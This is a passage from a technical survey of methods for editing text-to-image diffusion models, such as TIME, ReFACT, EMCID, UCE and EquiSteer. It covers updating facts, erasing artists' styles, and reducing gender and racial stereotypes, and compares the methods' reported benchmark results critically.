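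ReFACT edits also affect some words that weren't in the edited prompt. Changing "a cat" also changed kittens, and changing "apple" also changed Granny Smiths. The edits sometimes alter too much of the picture. When the researchers tried to give a celebrity glasses, ReFACT changed the whole face and made the person unrecognisable, whereas TIME kept the face.

The best layer to edit depended on the edit. In validation, layer 9 of the encoder worked best for TIMED and layer 7 for RoAD. For six facial expressions, such as anger and surprise, editing the lower layers had the strongest effect. Arad and colleagues take this to mean that emotions are encoded in the lower layers. That could be right, but Hase and colleagues' results for GPT-J are a reason not to assume that information is stored in the layers where editing works best.

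Basu and colleagues chose their site by causal tracing, which had singled out the first attention layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Their method, DiffQuickFix, changes that layer's output matrix, which processes what attention has gathered before it enters the residual stream. The equation is the same as TIME's with other inputs. To remove Van Gogh's style, $k_i$ is the vector that reaches the matrix at the last token of "Van Gogh", and $v_i$ is what the old matrix produces for "painting":

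$$\min_{W} \sum_i \|W k_i - v_i\|^2 + \lambda\|W - W_{\text{out}}\|^2$$

The edit takes about a second, compared with more than six minutes for fine-tuning the denoiser. After an edit to update the US president, the images' average CLIP score fell from 0.28 to 0.23 for the old answer, Donald Trump, and rose from 0.22 to 0.29 for the new one, Joe Biden. Removing up to ten styles and objects together worked about as well as removing them one at a time. It's hard to say how specific the edits are, because Basu and colleagues didn't use TIMED and mainly offer example pictures to show the effect on neighbouring concepts, such as Monet's style remaining after Van Gogh's is removed.

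### Hundreds of concepts in one edit

Companies may want to remove many artists' styles from an image generator or correct many outdated facts in it. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed EMCID for this in *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. It edits the second feed-forward matrix in 11 of the 12 layers of CLIP's text encoder. They assumed that the encoder holds most of the meaning of words and the denoiser holds most of the visual detail, so they expected editing the encoder to harm image quality less than editing the denoiser would.

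EMCID first handles each concept separately. It searches for an offset to the layer's output that makes the source prompt behave like the destination prompt in two ways: the encoder's final vectors should match, and so should the noise that the denoiser predicts. Then it writes all the results into the weights together:

$$W^* = W_0 + \alpha(V_1 - W_0K_1)K_1^\top\big[(1-\alpha)K_0K_0^\top + \alpha K_1K_1^\top\big]^{-1}$$

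$K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new keys and values, and $K_0$ holds keys from a large set of image captions. With α = 0.5 this is MEMIT's formula, and a larger α gives stronger edits but disrupts other concepts more. Unlike TIME's formula, this one uses information about the inputs it should leave unchanged. The final step takes 10 seconds for 300 concepts. The searches take up to 92 seconds each, so 300 could take more than seven hours on one graphics card, though they can run in parallel.

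Xiong and colleagues tested EMCID by turning up to 300 kinds of object into others, for example a timber wolf into a tiger, and asking an image classifier what the pictures showed. EMCID's success rate held up as the number of edits grew, while the rates for TIME, ReFACT and the other methods they tried dropped quickly. This doesn't agree well with Arad and colleagues, who made 90 ReFACT edits in a row and found them almost as good as single ones. But the tasks differ a lot. Arad and colleagues mixed edits to roles, appearances and colours and had CLIP choose between two descriptions, which is an easier test than a classifier with a thousand categories.

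A second task corrected names for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates the wrong image, such as "snowbird", another name for a junco. After 140 such corrections, the classifier's confidence in the right answer rose by 0.57 for simple prompts and 0.35 for more varied ones, but its confidence for classes that nobody had edited fell by 0.14. Matching the denoiser's predictions helped less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. In a test with 100 edits, dropping this step lowered the confidence gain on varied prompts only from 0.53 to 0.51.

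Erasing artists' styles was easier and only required editing layers 7 to 10. EMCID removed 1,000 styles with little effect on general image quality, whereas UCE, which edits cross-attention, had ruined the model by the time it had removed 500. But removing Vincent van Gogh's style didn't remove *The Starry Night*, which Stable Diffusion has memorised, so the researchers had to erase the painting by name.

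EMCID also failed to stop the model from producing nudity, because many prompts lead to it without using the word. UCE reduced the number of such images by 65 percent. Applying both methods to one model kept nearly all the benefits of each.

For gender, EMCID mixes the values for "male doctor" and "female doctor" and adjusts the proportions over several rounds until the pictures are close to balanced. On a scale where 0 is an even split and 1 means only one gender appears, the average for 37 jobs fell from 0.62 to 0.23 when the researchers edited one job at a time, and to 0.33 when they edited all 37 together.

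### Changing the vector of one word

EmbEdit (He, Zhang and Zhao, 2024, *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment*) makes the smallest edit of all, changing only one token's stored vector, the 768 numbers that Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder looks up for it. To turn bears into polar bears, the method adjusts the vector for "bear" by gradient descent until the gap between the encoder's outputs for "bear" and "polar bear" has shrunk to 20 or 30 percent of its original size. Restoring the old vector undoes the edit completely.

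To justify the choice, He and colleagues showed that the stored vectors contain information about colour. They took 100 red and 100 yellow objects and trained a simple classifier on 80 percent of them. It predicted the colour of the rest with 90 percent accuracy.

If a prompt doesn't contain the edited token, the model processes it exactly as before. In a TIME-edited model, by contrast, the bear edit produced a panda's head on a polar bear's body. On TIMED, EmbEdit scored 93.2 percent for efficacy, 82.7 percent for generality and 77.1 percent for specificity. The specificity score is surprisingly low, since the unedited model scored 88.6 percent and the edit shouldn't affect most neighbouring prompts. The drop presumably comes from prompts that share a token with the edited phrase. In an example from He and colleagues, editing "strawberry ice cream" changes the vectors for both "ice" and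 "cream", and a bucket of ice then turns red.

The same property limits generality, because an edit to the vector for "dog" can't affect "puppy", and an edit to "CEO" can't affect "the head of a large company". A high generality score from EmbEdit therefore mostly reflects prompts that repeat the edited word in a new setting, such as "a bear on beach". Its gender results have the same limitation, since every test prompt contained the job title. In those tests, the share of women rose from 5.6 to 39.6 percent in pictures of CEOs and fell from 80.6 to 57.6 percent in pictures of teachers.

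He and colleagues also tried 77 edits in a row. EmbEdit still achieved 96.6 percent efficacy, though its specificity fell to 69.9 percent. TIME produced only speckled noise, but they had used its default λ of 0.1, whereas Orgad and colleagues had raised λ to 1,000 for 82 edits made together. The two-dimensional example, where the neighbour's output overshot from length 1 to 1.33, suggests a possible reason for the failure. When λ is small, each edit can push outputs further outside their usual range, and the next edit starts from there.

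EmbEdit also worked well on SD-XL, with 92.9 percent efficacy and 87.7 percent specificity. TIME failed entirely on SD-XL with its default setting. With a better λ, it reached only 51.4 percent generality, compared with 77.9 percent for EmbEdit.

### Editing a few cross-attention layers

TIME edits every cross-attention layer, but LocoGen's prompt swaps suggested that two to five adjacent layers control most of what researchers want to change. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues therefore built LocoEdit, which changes the key and value matrices only in the layers that LocoGen identifies. It uses TIME's loss with one vector per prompt, taken from the last token of the subject, such as "Gogh" in "Van Gogh".

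Results varied by model:

| Model | Style | Objects and facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, OpenJourney | Largest drop in CLIP score | Edits worked |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, SD-XL | Smaller drop | Edits worked |
| DeepFloyd | Failed | Failed |

LocoGen found controlling layers in DeepFloyd, but editing them produced incoherent images. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues attribute this to DeepFloyd's T5 text encoder, which spreads information about a style across the whole prompt instead of concentrating it in the last token. Remapping one token therefore leaves much of Van Gogh's style in place, and they expect that remapping every token would destroy too much else.

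On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoEdit did about as well as DiffQuickFix and two fine-tuning methods at removing styles. It was better than DiffQuickFix at updating facts and slightly worse than the other methods at changing objects. Side effects were small on 320 everyday prompts, where the unedited model had a CLIP score of 30.04. After style edits, the score was 29.99 with LocoEdit and 29.61 with DiffQuickFix. After object edits, it was 29.40 with LocoEdit and 29.32 with DiffQuickFix.

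The researchers also report that editing the chosen layers works better than editing all of them, which would be a good reason to locate associations before editing them. Their evidence is a handful of example pictures in which editing all the layers gave wrong results for some objects and facts. They don't compare the chosen layers with a few layers picked at random.

### Scores on the same test

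Three papers after the first one reported scores on TIMED with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Tested by | Method | Part it changes | Efficacy, % | Generality, % | Specificity, % |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arad and colleagues | None | – | 4.3 | 6.2 | 95.7 |
| | TIME | All cross-attention layers | 83.2 | 64.1 | 76.0 |
| | ReFACT | One encoder feed-forward layer | 98.2 | 88.0 | 79.2 |
| Xiong and colleagues | ReFACT | One encoder feed-forward layer | 92.1 | 81.8 | 78.8 |
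| | EMCID | 11 encoder feed-forward layers | 81.6 | 81.0 | 73.3 |
| He and colleagues | None | – | 11.0 | 12.0 | 88.6 |
| | TIME | All cross-attention layers | 87.2 | 69.9 | 66.5 |
| | EmbEdit | One token's stored vector | 93.2 | 82.7 | 77.1 |

Methods can be reliably compared only when the same team tested them. Arad and colleagues measured a specificity for TIME nearly ten points higher than He and colleagues did, probably because Arad's team used a larger CLIP model to classify the pictures. He and colleagues used the same classifier as Orgad and colleagues, and replicated the original figures for TIME to within two points.

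TIME does worse in both comparisons that include it. No method comes close to the unedited model's specificity on TIMED, whichever part of the model it edits. ReFACT did much better on RoAD, so part of the difficulty comes from TIMED's prompts, which test whether an edit can turn a puppy green without changing a wolf.

### Does a successful edit show where the association is?

Most of these papers justify where they edit with a claim about where the model stores its knowledge. Arad and colleagues point to feed-forward layers, Basu and colleagues to the first attention layer, and He and colleagues to the stored token vectors. Orgad and colleagues argue more modestly that text takes on visual meaning in cross-attention. All of them showed that editing their chosen site worked. They can't all have found the one place that stores the association, so a successful edit must be weak evidence that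 the edited site stores it.

The sites all lie on the same path. The stored vectors feed the encoder's layers, the encoder's output feeds the cross-attention matrices, and those matrices shape the image. A change at any site alters everything after it, whether the association between roses and red is stored before that site, after it or in several places.

These edits also redirect a request more than they rewrite knowledge. After TIME's edit, a prompt for roses reaches the rest of the denoiser as something like "blue roses", and the denoiser draws what it would have drawn for that before the edit. Its tendency to draw red roses may be intact. This fits the correlation between TIME's success and what the unedited model could already draw. It also fits a limit of ReFACT, which can't make someone president if the model can't already draw them. Arad and colleagues first had to teach the model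 the new face under an invented word, using a personalisation method called DreamBooth. They then redirected "The President of the United States" to that word.

The evidence for a site would be stronger if the same edit failed everywhere else. DiffQuickFix comes closest to showing this, because it worked in the encoder's first attention layer and failed in the other 11. But ReFACT works in feed-forward layers 7 and 9, and EMCID removed artists' styles by changing only layers 7 to 10, so a style edit doesn't have to change the first layer. The difference may lie in how the methods choose their targets. DiffQuickFix copies what a single layer would have contributed for "painting", and in a late layer that may be too little to outweigh what earlier layers have already added about Van Gogh. ReFACT and EMCID search for a value that changes the final result. The choice of method also affected how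 suitable the text encoder as a whole seemed. It looked like a poor site when Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned it and a very good one when Arad and colleagues edited it with ReFACT.

EmbEdit's colour classifier shows that a word's stored vector contains clues to colour, but not that the generator relies on them. Even a vector that only identified something as a fruit or a fire engine would help a classifier predict its colour.

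The choice of site does affect which prompts an edit can reach. Changing a token's vector affects only prompts containing that token. Editing the encoder can also reach related words, such as "kitten", if their activations resemble those of the edited word. The reach of a cross-attention edit depends on how similar the encoder's output vectors are, which may be why UCE could suppress nudity that no single word accounts for. For a stereotype, reach matters more than where the association is stored, because people who want varied pictures of executives will describe them in many ways, and an edit tied to one job title would miss most of them.

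### Work since 2024

The methods in this section are now mostly of historical interest. Their tests used U-Net models, largely Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. TIME's main argument for where it edits the model doesn't apply to generators with joint attention, where the text's keys and values also depend on the unfinished image.

More recent work has tended to intervene in other ways. For instance, a 2025 method by Zarei and colleagues trains a few blocks of PixArt-α. Like DeepFloyd, PixArt-α uses a T5 encoder, but training doesn't require finding one token that carries the style, the step where LocoEdit failed.

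Two methods from 2026, one by Chen and colleagues and one by Zaleska and colleagues, steer the model while it generates an image and leave its weights unchanged. Neither needs a source prompt whose words match those of a destination prompt. But whoever runs the model has to apply the steering for every image, whereas a TIME edit is saved in the weights and stays in any copy of the edited model.

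## Removing stereotypes from image generators

Researchers have long suspected that image generators get their stereotypes from their training pictures. The link was hard to measure because nobody had labelled the people in those pictures. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a public collection of about 400 million web images and their accompanying text.

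An object detector drew a box around each person. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels were unreliable below that size. This left about 200 million boxes in 108 million images. They used three vision-language models to label the apparent gender of people in a sample of 3 million boxes, then trained a classifier mainly on the boxes where all three labels matched. The classifier labelled every box as male, female, mixed or unclear. The researchers labelled apparent race and ethnicity in a similar way, using seven categories.

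Two people annotated 648 images to check the classifier's labels. The classifier never confused men with women, although it sometimes chose a gender where the annotators found the image unclear. Its race labels were much less certain, and it agreed with the annotators only moderately well, about as well as they agreed with each other.

Men appeared in 42 percent of the boxes and women in 35 percent. White people appeared in about 28 percent, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. When a caption contained a word about crime, Middle Eastern people appeared about three times as often as they did in the collection overall.

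### How much the data predict

Girrbach and colleagues also looked at individual words, because a shortage of women can't explain why generators draw nurses as women. They took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and collected the images whose captions contained each word. Among the images that showed only men or only women, they calculated the share with women. They then generated up to 100 usable pictures per word with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 and calculated the same share.

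The two shares had a correlation of 0.80. A straight line fitted to the data explained 63 to 64 percent of the variation between words in Stable Diffusion's pictures. For CLIP, the measure was whether a word's vector was closer to pictures of women or of men, and the line explained 57 to 71 percent of the variation, depending on the pictures used.

These figures don't mean that the data cause about two-thirds of the bias and the model adds the rest, because the linear fit could be just as good if the model exaggerated every imbalance by the same factor. The researchers also didn't train a model on rebalanced data, which would be a more direct test. Kandpal and colleagues did that kind of test for trivia by deleting the relevant documents and retraining. Stable Diffusion also learned from subsets of LAION-5B, a larger collection that Girrbach and colleagues expect to be similar. Even so, a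 correlation of 0.80 over so many words makes it hard to believe that the data play only a small part.

The prediction counts only direct (first-order) pairings of a word with pictures of men or women. Suppose "welder" often appears in captions with "workshop", and "workshop" usually accompanies pictures of men. A model could then link welders to men through "workshop", and the count for "welder" would miss some of this. The prediction also leaves out the effects of the training procedure. Allowing the line to curve improved the fit by only one to three percentage points, so Girrbach and colleagues think indirect links are a more promising explanation for what the prediction misses. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white.

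### Aiming for a share

A fact edit, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, has one target answer, while a gender stereotype edit has a target share of women across images generated from many random seeds. Researchers have to choose that share, and most choose half.

An even split between men and women is hard to reach by editing $W_V$, because the value for "CEO" is the same for every seed. If the edit moves that value all the way to the one for "female CEO", nearly every CEO will be a woman, which reverses the stereotype. The edit has to move the value only far enough that the random noise leads to a woman in about half of the pictures. This distance differs between jobs, and researchers usually find it by generating pictures and counting the women.

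Edits for different jobs also interfere with one another. Orgad and colleagues found that their edit for software developers also changed the images of CEOs. With dozens of jobs to edit, later edits could undo the balance achieved by earlier ones.

### How UCE works

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, addresses both problems. In Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, the editor supplies a list *E* of concepts to change and a list *P* of concepts to preserve. As in TIME, the edit changes the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. For each matrix, UCE minimises

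$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\|W'c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\|W'c_j - Wc_j\|^2$$

The first sum pulls each edited concept towards its target $v_i^*$. The second, which replaces TIME's general penalty on change, keeps the output for each preserved concept where it was. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W' = \Big(\sum_{c_i \in E} v_i^*c_i^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} Wc_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i \in E} c_ic_i^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} c_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

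The same formula can erase an artist's style, by using the output for "art" as the target. For a stereotype, the target is a mixture:

$$v_i^* = W(c_i + \alpha_1a_1 + \alpha_2a_2 + \dots + \alpha_pa_p)$$

Here $c_i$ is the vector for a profession, and $a_1$ to $a_p$ are vectors for attributes such as "male" and "female". Each α sets how much of an attribute to add. UCE finds these numbers with a loop:

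1. Generate pictures for each profession on the edit list, and have CLIP classify the people in them.
2. If every attribute is within five percentage points of its desired share, move the profession to the preserve list.
3. For the other professions, set each α in proportion to the gap between the current and desired shares, and calculate new targets.
4. Recalculate the matrices with the closed-form solution, then repeat until the edit list is empty.

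Moving finished professions to the preserve list protects them from later edits and avoids generating more test pictures for them. (The published pseudocode subtracts the desired share from the current one. With a positive step size, this would add more of the gender that is already too common, so the sign is presumably a slip.)

### What the preserve list can disturb

The two-dimensional example used for TIME also shows a cost of preserving particular inputs. *W* is again the identity matrix, and the edit should send (1, 0) to (0, 1). TIME dragged the neighbour (0.8, 0.6) along with the edited token. Suppose that UCE now has this neighbour on its preserve list. Two inputs that point in different directions completely determine a two-by-two matrix, so UCE can satisfy both conditions exactly:

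$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.33 \\ 1 & -0.33 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edit moves the token to its target and keeps the neighbour in place. But it also moves the unlisted input (0, 1) to (1.33, −0.33), even though that input is orthogonal to the edited token and TIME did not move it. This happens because the neighbour is 0.8 times the edited token plus 0.6 times (0, 1). When the edit moves the first part, the second part must move the opposite way to keep the neighbour in place.

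If the two lists together don't cover all 768 dimensions of Stable Diffusion 1.4's token vectors, the matrix in the second bracket has no inverse. UCE therefore adds a preservation term for every coordinate axis. If these terms have weight λ and the preserve list is otherwise empty, UCE becomes TIME. In the example, they have this effect:

| Input | Before the edit | No extra terms | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
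|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.19, 0.81) | (0.60, 0.40) |
| Preserved (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.66, 0.74) | (0.56, 0.84) |
| Unlisted (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.33, −0.33) | (0.84, 0.16) | (0.14, 0.86) |

A larger λ holds the unlisted input closer to its original position, but it weakens the edit and lets the preserved neighbour move. Such conflicts are much easier to avoid in 768 dimensions, and a long preserve list can cover many neighbours. The list for an edit to a single profession, such as firefighter, contains 225 professions. Anything not on the list has only the general protection of the extra terms.

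### UCE on the professions it edited

Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on 35 professions from WinoBias, with 250 pictures for each. Their measure of imbalance is

$$\Delta = \frac{|p_{\text{desired}} - p_{\text{actual}}|}{p_{\text{desired}}}$$

When the desired share of each gender is half, Δ is 0 for an even split and 1 when only one gender appears. The average Δ across professions fell from 0.67 to 0.22. For a profession with the average Δ before and after, the rarer gender's share would have risen from about 17 percent to 39 percent.

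TIME scored 0.44 in the same test, and adding UCE's preservation term lowered that to 0.31. So the preservation term seems to account for a little more than half of UCE's advantage over TIME. The rest presumably comes from adjusting the targets for each profession.

Results for individual professions varied widely around the average. The imbalance for librarians fell from 0.86 to 0.07, but for developers it fell only from 0.90 to 0.51. It rose for some professions that were already close to balanced, from 0.06 to 0.40 for counsellors and from 0.15 to 0.31 for writers.

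The average Δ of 0.22 is odd given the stopping rule. A profession leaves the edit list when its share of women is between 45 and 55 percent, a Δ of no more than 0.1. The higher average suggests that many professions drifted after UCE froze them, or that the counts during editing were unreliable. The loop doesn't measure a profession again once it is on the preserve list. The loop also uses CLIP to set the α values, and the evaluation uses CLIP to score the results, so it could miss a systematic error in CLIP's judgement of gender.

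Gandikota and colleagues used UCE, which can handle more than two attributes at once, to broaden the mix of races in the generated images. They judged these results only by eye because they considered race too difficult to classify reliably. The example images look more varied, but without counts it's impossible to tell how close UCE came to its target.

Race and gender are also linked in the model. Of 100 pictures of "a black person", 48 showed men, compared with 96 of 100 for "a native american person". Adding more Native American people to pictures of a profession could therefore make the gender balance worse.

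### MIST and combined identities

Balancing gender and race separately could still leave almost all of the women in the images white. Yesiltepe, Akdemir and Yanardag (2024) therefore designed *MIST* to balance combinations of gender, race and age. MIST also edits the cross-attention key and value matrices, but it works through only one token, the end-of-text marker.

The researchers showed that they could replace this marker, which ReFACT also used to represent a whole prompt, with the one from "Asian male person with eyeglasses" and change those attributes while leaving the rest of the picture much the same. Let $c_s$ be the marker's vector for the original prompt, such as "a nurse", and $c_g^{(k)}$ its vector for the *k*-th explicit version, such as "a female nurse". MIST minimises

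$$\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big\|W'(c_g^{(k)} - c_s)\big\|^2 + \lambda\|W' - W\|^2$$

It adjusts the matrices gradually until CLIP finds an even mix in 200 pictures. UCE moves the output for "nurse" to a new mixture, whereas MIST shrinks the differences between the outputs for "a nurse" and for explicit versions such as "a male nurse". MIST's edit could make it harder to request a male nurse, because the marker in that prompt would produce nearly the same keys and values as the marker in a prompt for any nurse. The word "male" still has its own vector, which may be enough to produce a male nurse.

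On nine professions, MIST cut the average gender imbalance from 0.86 to 0.14, compared with 0.28 for UCE and 0.38 for TIME. The UCE and TIME figures for all nine professions are identical to those Gandikota and colleagues published earlier, but the figures for the unedited model differ. Yesiltepe and colleagues therefore probably copied the older results, so the three methods may not have been tested in quite the same way.

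For combined identities, they classified 500 pictures per test and found a nearly even mix in most cases. They advise caution about the combinations of gender and race because CLIP has its own racial biases.

### LightFair and the text encoder

*LightFair* (2025) presents evidence that the vector for "CEO" already leans male when it leaves the text encoder, so a cross-attention edit would have to compensate for a bias introduced earlier. In CLIP's shared space for text and images, the vector for "CEO" is closer to the average vector for pictures of men, and "nurse" is closer to the average for pictures of women. Across 80 occupations, a larger difference between these two distances tended to accompany a stronger gender bias in the generated pictures.

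The denoiser then makes the bias worse. For six occupations, the difference was larger in the finished pictures than in the text vectors. This supports the idea that the stereotype starts in the encoder, but also means balancing the encoder may not be enough.

LightFair fine-tunes the encoder with LoRA, mainly to place the vector for a neutral prompt at an equal distance from each group's average picture. *LightFair* proves that, under certain assumptions, equal distances give equal probabilities. Other terms in the training objective keep the groups' pictures equally faithful to their prompts and keep the neutral vector close to its original meaning.

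The generator uses the original encoder for the first quarter of denoising and the edited one after that. This preserves the overall composition, because gender is hard to make out in the early, noisy images. Switching much later hardly reduced the bias, since the person's gender had already taken shape.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, LightFair reduced its measure of gender bias from 0.73 to 0.30 and of racial bias from 0.54 to 0.18. In version 2.1, gender bias fell from 0.85 to 0.33 and racial bias from 0.63 to 0.40. The remaining bias could come from the denoiser, and the training may also have left the encoder only partly balanced.

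### Choosing a gender for each picture

UCE, MIST and LightFair all change weights and rely on the random noise to produce a mixture of people. A generator can instead choose a group at random for each picture and steer the image towards it, leaving the weights unchanged. The steering then only has to be strong enough to produce the chosen group, so it doesn't have to find a balancing point for each job. It can still change things that it shouldn't.

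*Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the prompt "face of successful man with his house". When earlier methods changed the man's race, they sometimes also made his house more run-down. This replaces one stereotype with another, even though a count of races would show an improvement.

Their method, entanglement-free attention, tries to confine the change to the person. It adds an extra set of scores to cross-attention:

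$$\text{EFA}_a(z) = \text{softmax}\left(\left[\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d},\; \text{AP}_a(z)\right]\right)[V, V_a]$$

Here *z* is the half-finished image, and $V_a$ contains the values that the model calculates for an attribute such as "female" with its existing $W_V$. AP is a small trained network that sets how strongly each part of the image attends to those values. It can give "female" a high score on a face and a score near zero on the house behind it.

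Park and colleagues trained AP on pictures from the original generator, using outlines that separated people from their surroundings. One part of the training paired a picture of a woman with a prompt for a man, and AP had to restore the woman. A penalty discouraged it from changing anything outside her outline. Another part used prompts that matched the picture and discouraged AP from making any change. AP doesn't need outlines during generation.

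They tested entanglement-free attention on 36 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 160 pictures per occupation. Their measure of gender imbalance, which for two groups is the same as UCE's Δ, fell from 0.71 to 0.06, while UCE reached 0.34. Choosing each picture's gender by a fair coin flip would also average about 0.06 with this many pictures, so the method left almost nothing to correct. When the prompts also described a background, entanglement-free attention stayed at 0.06 but UCE rose to 0.49.

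The surroundings also changed much less than with UCE. The areas outside the person scored 32.5 decibels on a scale of how closely two images match, where higher means a closer match, compared with 21.0 for UCE. Training without the outlines still gave 29.3, so the outlines help but aren't the main reason for the advantage.

### DebFilter and a fixed offset

Entanglement-free attention needs a trained network. Lee and Kim (2026), in *DebFilter*, use a single offset for the word that names the person, which they calculate once and reuse for other jobs. They start with a neutral prompt, such as "a person who works as a firefighter", and an explicit prompt that reverses the usual gender. They then look for a value *v* for "firefighter" that makes the output of cross-attention match the output for the explicit prompt:

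$$\min_v \sum_i \Big\|A_{im}v - \Big(O_i^* - \sum_{j \neq m} A_{ij}v_j\Big)\Big\|^2$$

In this formula, *m* is the position of "firefighter" in the prompt, $A_{ij}$ is the attention from image position *i* to word *j*, and $O_i^*$ is the output for the explicit prompt. They solve this for all 16 cross-attention layers in the first two denoising steps, then convert the results into one change to the word's vector. Averaging the changes for CEO, firefighter and driver gives the offset. They subtract the offset to turn women into men instead.

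DebFilter changes only a chosen share of the pictures. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, it reduced the gender imbalance from 0.883 to 0.050 for engineers, from 0.950 to 0.050 for nurses, and from 0.617 to 0.250 for doctors, but increased it from 0.317 to 0.417 for hairdressers. The right share depends on the original mixture for each job, so someone has to measure that mixture before choosing how many pictures to change. For example, about 81 percent of the doctors were men, so changing half of the pictures should leave only about 40 percent men.

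On SD-XL, Lee and Kim report that the average share of the more common gender fell from 83.25 to 62.10 percent. The lowest score among the other methods they list was 81.57 percent. Random variation keeps this measure above 50 percent in practice, even for an unbiased generator. A generator equally likely to show either gender would average about 62 percent with ten pictures per job and about 54 percent with 100.

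Because the offset applies to one word, DebFilter can also treat two people in the same picture differently. In examples for "a doctor and a nurse", it made the doctor a woman and the nurse a man. These are selected pictures, so they don't show how often this works.

### EquiSteer and prompts that state a gender

When a prompt specifies a gender, as in "a male nurse", the generator should not choose one at random. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a gate meant to recognise such prompts. The method also steers the output of cross-attention, without changing any weights.

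EquiSteer first compares prompts with and without an attribute to find a steering vector $s_a$ for each layer and denoising step. When generation starts, a gate takes the dot product of this vector with the output at every image position in one chosen layer. The maximum is usually much higher for a prompt that states the attribute than for a neutral prompt. If it is above a threshold halfway between the average maxima for the two kinds of prompt, EquiSteer does not steer the image.

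Otherwise, it picks an attribute at random and changes the output *o* of each cross-attention layer to

$$o' = (I - UU^\top)o + \alpha s_a$$

The columns of *U* span the directions of all the attributes, such as male and female. The first term removes the output's components along those directions, so the image is less likely to show a mixture of attributes. The second term adds the chosen attribute, with α set to match its usual strength when a prompt specifies it. The method then restores the output's original length.

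Gaintseva and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures for each of eight professions with Stable Diffusion 1.5. On average, the rarer gender's share was 40.3 percentage points away from half, and EquiSteer reduced this gap to 5.1 points. Women rose from 3.0 to 48.3 percent of the pictured CEOs, and men from 0.7 to 43.2 percent of the pictured nurses. The average gap also fell from 38.1 to 7.5 points in SD-XL and from 47.3 to 9.7 points in SANA.

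Each part of the method mattered. Adding the steering vector alone left a gap of 16.5 points, and removing the old attribute first reduced it to 9.5. But without the gate, only about 73 percent of the pictures showed a man when the prompt asked for one, compared with more than 99 percent with it.

EquiSteer can also balance gender, race, age and body type in the same picture. In SD-XL, the gender gap fell to 1.2 points and the race gap fell from 19.2 to 4.7, but gaps of about 16 points remained for age and body type. The gaps measure each attribute separately, so they don't show whether combinations such as elderly Asian women appear as often as they should.

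### Weight edits and steering compared

Other teams have also tested UCE, so its original results can be compared with theirs. The table puts their gender scores on UCE's scale, where 0 is an even split and 1 means only one gender appears. *LightFair* uses its own measure, so its row is only roughly comparable.

| Tested by | Model | Unedited | With UCE |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gandikota and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | 0.67 | 0.22 |
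| Park and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Gaintseva and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| *LightFair* | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The teams used different professions and prompts, but that can't easily explain a range this wide. Gaintseva and colleagues found women in only 2.7 percent of pictures of CEOs after UCE, although CEO was a profession that Gandikota and colleagues had edited successfully. The UCE model's images in that comparison also matched their prompts badly, with a CLIP score of 18.1 against 26.4 for the unedited model. Gandikota and colleagues saw damage of this size only when they erased 500 or more artists, so the edit in the later test may have gone wrong. But no other team got results as good as the original ones, which suggests that UCE's results are at least difficult to reproduce.

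The two best results from steering came from methods that choose a group at random for each picture. This helps them largely regardless of how well they capture the model's stereotype, because the pictures will be balanced as long as the steering reliably produces the chosen group. It is also easy to change the target from half women to some other share, whereas UCE would have to run its loop again.

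Steering has to run for every picture, so it best suits a company that controls its own image service. A weight edit is more convenient for a model that anyone can download, but it can't stop people from using the original weights if those are already public. Users can just as easily leave out a steering program.

As with TIME, neither the weight edits nor steering necessarily removes the association between CEOs and men. The edits don't change the denoiser's image layers, and the stereotype returns as soon as steering stops.

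Most of these methods also depend on separate cross-attention layers, so models with joint attention need a different kind of steering, such as FAIRFLOW's.

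## Whether stereotype edits hold on other prompts

Orgad and colleagues tuned TIME on one prompt per job and tested it on five others, so their results show whether the edits hold on new prompts. They edited 35 jobs one at a time, for example moving "a CEO" towards "a female CEO" or "a nurse" towards "a male nurse". For each job, they searched for the λ that produced women in close to half the images. For CEO, they tuned on "A photo of a CEO" and tested on "A painting of a CEO", "A CEO working", "A CEO laughing", "A CEO in the workplace" and "A CEO digital art".

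### The same job in a new scene

On the test prompts, the average gender imbalance Δ fell from 0.57 to 0.28 (0 is an even split and 1 means only one gender appears). The number of jobs with a Δ of 0.2 or less rose from 8 to 14. But five of the original eight (clerks, cooks, counsellors, designers and supervisors) rose above 0.2 after their own edits.

| Job | λ | Women before, % | Women after, % |
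|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Farmer | 20,000 | 2.4 | 49.6 |
| Housekeeper | 0.01 | 99.2 | 56.0 |
| CEO | 60,000 | 4.0 | 35.2 |
| Construction worker | 17,000 | 1.6 | 11.2 |
| Nurse | 30,000 | 100.0 | 92.0 |
| Teacher | 25,000 | 84.8 | 35.2 |
| Tailor | 50,000 | 25.6 | 70.4 |

If the search for λ succeeded, all of these jobs were close to 50 percent on the tuning prompt. The edit for nurses would then have balanced "A photo of a nurse", but it left almost only women in paintings of nurses and pictures of nurses at work. The edits for teachers and tailors reversed the original imbalance.

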